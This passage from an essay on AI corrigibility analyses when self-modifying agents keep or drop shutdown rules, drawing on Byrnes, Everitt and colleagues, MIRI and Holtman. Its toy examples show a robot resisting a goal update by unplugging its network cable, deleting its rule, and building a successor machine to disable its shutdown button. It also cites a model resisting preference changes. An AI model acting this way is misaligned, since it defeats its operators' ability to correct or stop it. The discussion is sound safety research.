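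Byrnes objected when another reader described this as fooling a recogniser. He imagined Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. No detector outside her head determines whether she has succeeded, and she would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe the forest was safe. But he conceded that Sally and her colleague Ahmed might mean slightly different things by "saving the rainforest". They would disagree about some strange cases, and each would think the other was exploiting a flaw in the concept.

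The example answers the worry about self-deception but not the one about gaps, because an agent can sincerely pursue a concept that differs from its operators' concept in exactly the cases that matter. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also admits this problem, under the name "nearest unblocked strategy", for agents that combine long-term goals with other kinds of motivation. Its author is still more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with motives unlike ours could reliably reject options to seek power over people, but he shares their alarm at relying on this.

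In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MIRI researcher Max Harms proposed training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, because moral values or other aims would give it reasons to resist shutdown. In Byrnes's sketch, this would mean dropping the paperclip score, so the agent would make paperclips only because people asked it to. This removes the reward for finding gaps in the concept of corrigibility, but the agent's behavior still depends entirely on that concept being right.

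Byrnes developed the proposal further in 2023. About two years later, he told the critic that he had become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research since then.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Even a good control score is of little use if the agent deletes it. Byrnes answers that any plan that includes deleting it would score badly for control. Whether this protects the score depends on how the agent evaluates changes to itself, which Everitt and colleagues studied for utilities defined on histories.

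In this model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that chooses the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time, which is more than a real agent could do. The modeled agent's utility depends on the history of its actions on the world and its observations, but not on the modifications.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then. The other two use their present utility function. An ignorant agent predicts the future as if its present policy would continue however it modifies itself, while a realistic agent correctly predicts that a modified version of itself will act differently.

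Suppose the robot in the button example has the utility function that gives 0 to any run containing "disable". Before it starts work, it can delete that rule. The modified robot would disable the button and get a task payoff of 9.

| Agent | Value of keeping the rule | Value of deleting it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 9 | Deletes it |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | May do either |
| Realistic | 7 | 0 | Keeps it |

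Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for the hedonistic agent to adopt a utility function that gives everything the highest possible value. They describe a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 forever. How it plays then no longer affects its utility. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving this utility, which would make it hard to stop.

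The ignorant agent sees no difference between two modifications as long as its immediate action in the world is the same, so it may damage itself by accident. Byrnes's proposal could also fail this way, since his argument covers only changes the agent plans, and he admits that an agent might stop being corrigible unthinkingly.

The proof for the realistic agent works forward one step at a time. At the first step, the agent's policy is optimal by its original utility function. Switching to a policy that acts worse by that function after some observation would lower the agent's expected utility now, so it doesn't switch. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may still make changes that don't affect the quality of its choices, such as speeding up its code. It may also adopt a policy that behaves badly in situations its own choices never lead to.

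The theorem doesn't cover an agent that tampers with its observations instead of its goal. A realistic chess program won't set its utility to 1, but it might alter the chessboard program to report victories. A utility function that includes actions can help, because it can assign lower utility to histories that include tampering.

### Keeping a good utility function, and defending a bad one

A realistic agent therefore preserves any full-history utility function that its designers get right, even without a separate rule against self-modification. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in omitting such a rule, because it would be hard to write one that allowed only useful improvements.

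This also weakens one argument against mixed goals. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes discusses an "Internal Competition Argument", according to which an agent that cares about both outcomes and other things will come to care only about outcomes as it reflects on itself. A realistic agent that maximises one combined score has no reason to make this change, because it judges the change by that score. The argument is stronger if the agent's control concept is inconsistent, since the outcome-seeking part might then exploit the inconsistencies.

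MIRI's material contains a similar result. Let U₁ be the utility function for the normal task and U₂ the utility function for shutting down. Suppose V equals U₁ in any world where nobody has ever pressed the shutdown button, and U₂ in any other world. An agent that maximises only U₁ would delete the code that switches it to U₂. An agent that maximises V keeps that code and builds successors that also follow V, because a successor that kept pursuing U₁ after a press would lower V. V is therefore stable, but, as in the 2015 theorems, it can give the agent a reason to cause or prevent a press.

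The same stability also preserves the designers' mistakes. Suppose they forgot to forbid distracting the operator, and the robot expects a utility of 9 from doing so. They notice the gap and prepare an update that adds "distract" to the forbidden acts. After the update, the robot would leave the button alone, which is worth 7 by its present utility function. It will therefore give up as much as 2 to stop the update. If it can unplug the network cable at a loss of 0.5, it will do so, because it then expects 8.5. The rule about "disable" keeps the robot from disabling the shutdown button but doesn't make it accept a new goal.

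Everitt and colleagues state this consequence for incorrectly specified utilities, but not as a theorem, because in their model only the agent can change its goal. They add that a realistic agent whose utility changes as it learns what people value would want to modify itself to stop learning. It might also stop exploring at random, which would undermine the learning methods that make some agents safely interruptible.

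MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, resisted changes to its preferences, as researchers had long predicted such systems would. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected that a follow-up study found similarly capable models that didn't behave this way. If so, capability alone can't explain the resistance. This disagreement doesn't affect the argument about realistic agents.

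For an agent to accept updates, its utility function has to score them. A rule against unplugging the cable has the same weakness as other lists of forbidden acts. Holtman's input terminal design instead uses a compensating term that makes an update worth as much as keeping the old goal. Byrnes's control score should also cover updates, because operators who can't change an agent's goal aren't fully in control of it. Even then, Holtman warns, people may not survive the discovery of a loophole, so a corrigible agent still needs the safest original utility function its designers can write.

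### Whether a successor's acts count

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a modified agent's later actions still belong to the same history. The robot that deletes its rule gets 0 because "disable" appears later in that history. But a separate machine's acts can appear in the robot's history only as things the robot observes, so a rule about the robot's own actions doesn't cover them.

Suppose the robot can build a small machine that disables the button. Building it subtracts 0.5, and having the button disabled subtracts 1 as before, so the robot expects 10 − 1.5 = 8.5.

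| First action | Is "disable" among the robot's own acts? | Does the button stay connected? | Utility if only the robot's own act is penalised | Utility if a disconnected button gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | no | yes | **7** | **7** |
| Disable | yes | no | **0** | **0** |
| Build the machine | no | no | **8.5** | **0** |

If the utility function penalizes only the robot's own interference with the button, the robot builds a machine to interfere with it instead. If the utility function scores the history of the world, including what other machines do, the robot leaves the button alone. It can't avoid the penalty by looking away while the machine works, because this utility function is computed from the robot's model of the world, which includes the machine's actions.

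A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* used murder to make the same point. An AI that wants more human lives will build successors that want this too, but an AI that objects only to committing murder itself won't necessarily pass that objection on without "extra machinery". The commenter compared the objection to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels this disgust may happily find someone or build something to pick them up instead, and may be glad to lose the feeling if it gets in the way.

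Byrnes replied that an agent can instead want the world to keep a certain property continuously, such as a person's power over it. This goal still covers the whole course of events, but because it doesn't mention the agent, the agent has a reason to build successors that serve it. The commenter agreed that such goals survive self-modification and carry over to successors, but called them consequentialist and doubted that Yudkowsky would disagree. He thought Byrnes had oversimplified Yudkowsky's view by treating it as a claim about preferences purely over the distant future.

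A goal about the world also gives the agent reasons to interfere with other people. Suppose a cleaner has a 0.1 chance of knocking out the button's wire. If the robot gets utility 0 when the button is disconnected, leaving the wire unguarded is worth 0.9 · 7 = 6.3. Guarding it at a loss of 0.5 is worth 6.5, so the robot guards it. That helps here, but the robot would have the same reason to stop its operators from replacing the button with a better one. A penalty on the robot's own act of disconnecting the button gives it no reason to stop them, but also no reason to protect the wire, since an accident would let it finish its work undisturbed.

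Byrnes considers a position between the two, based on responsibility. Someone who builds a robot to murder his friend has been a bad friend, even though he didn't pull the trigger. An agent could likewise count its machines' actions as its own. Byrnes isn't sure that this notion would be free of loopholes or survive close philosophical examination. A designer would have to decide whether it covers a contractor the agent pays, or a stranger who follows instructions the agent published.

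An agent with the right goal may also fail to pass it on to its successor. MIRI expects a successor smarter than its maker to differ from it internally, so tests of the earlier system may not apply to the later one. The agent then has the same problem its designers had, giving a goal to a system it may not fully understand.
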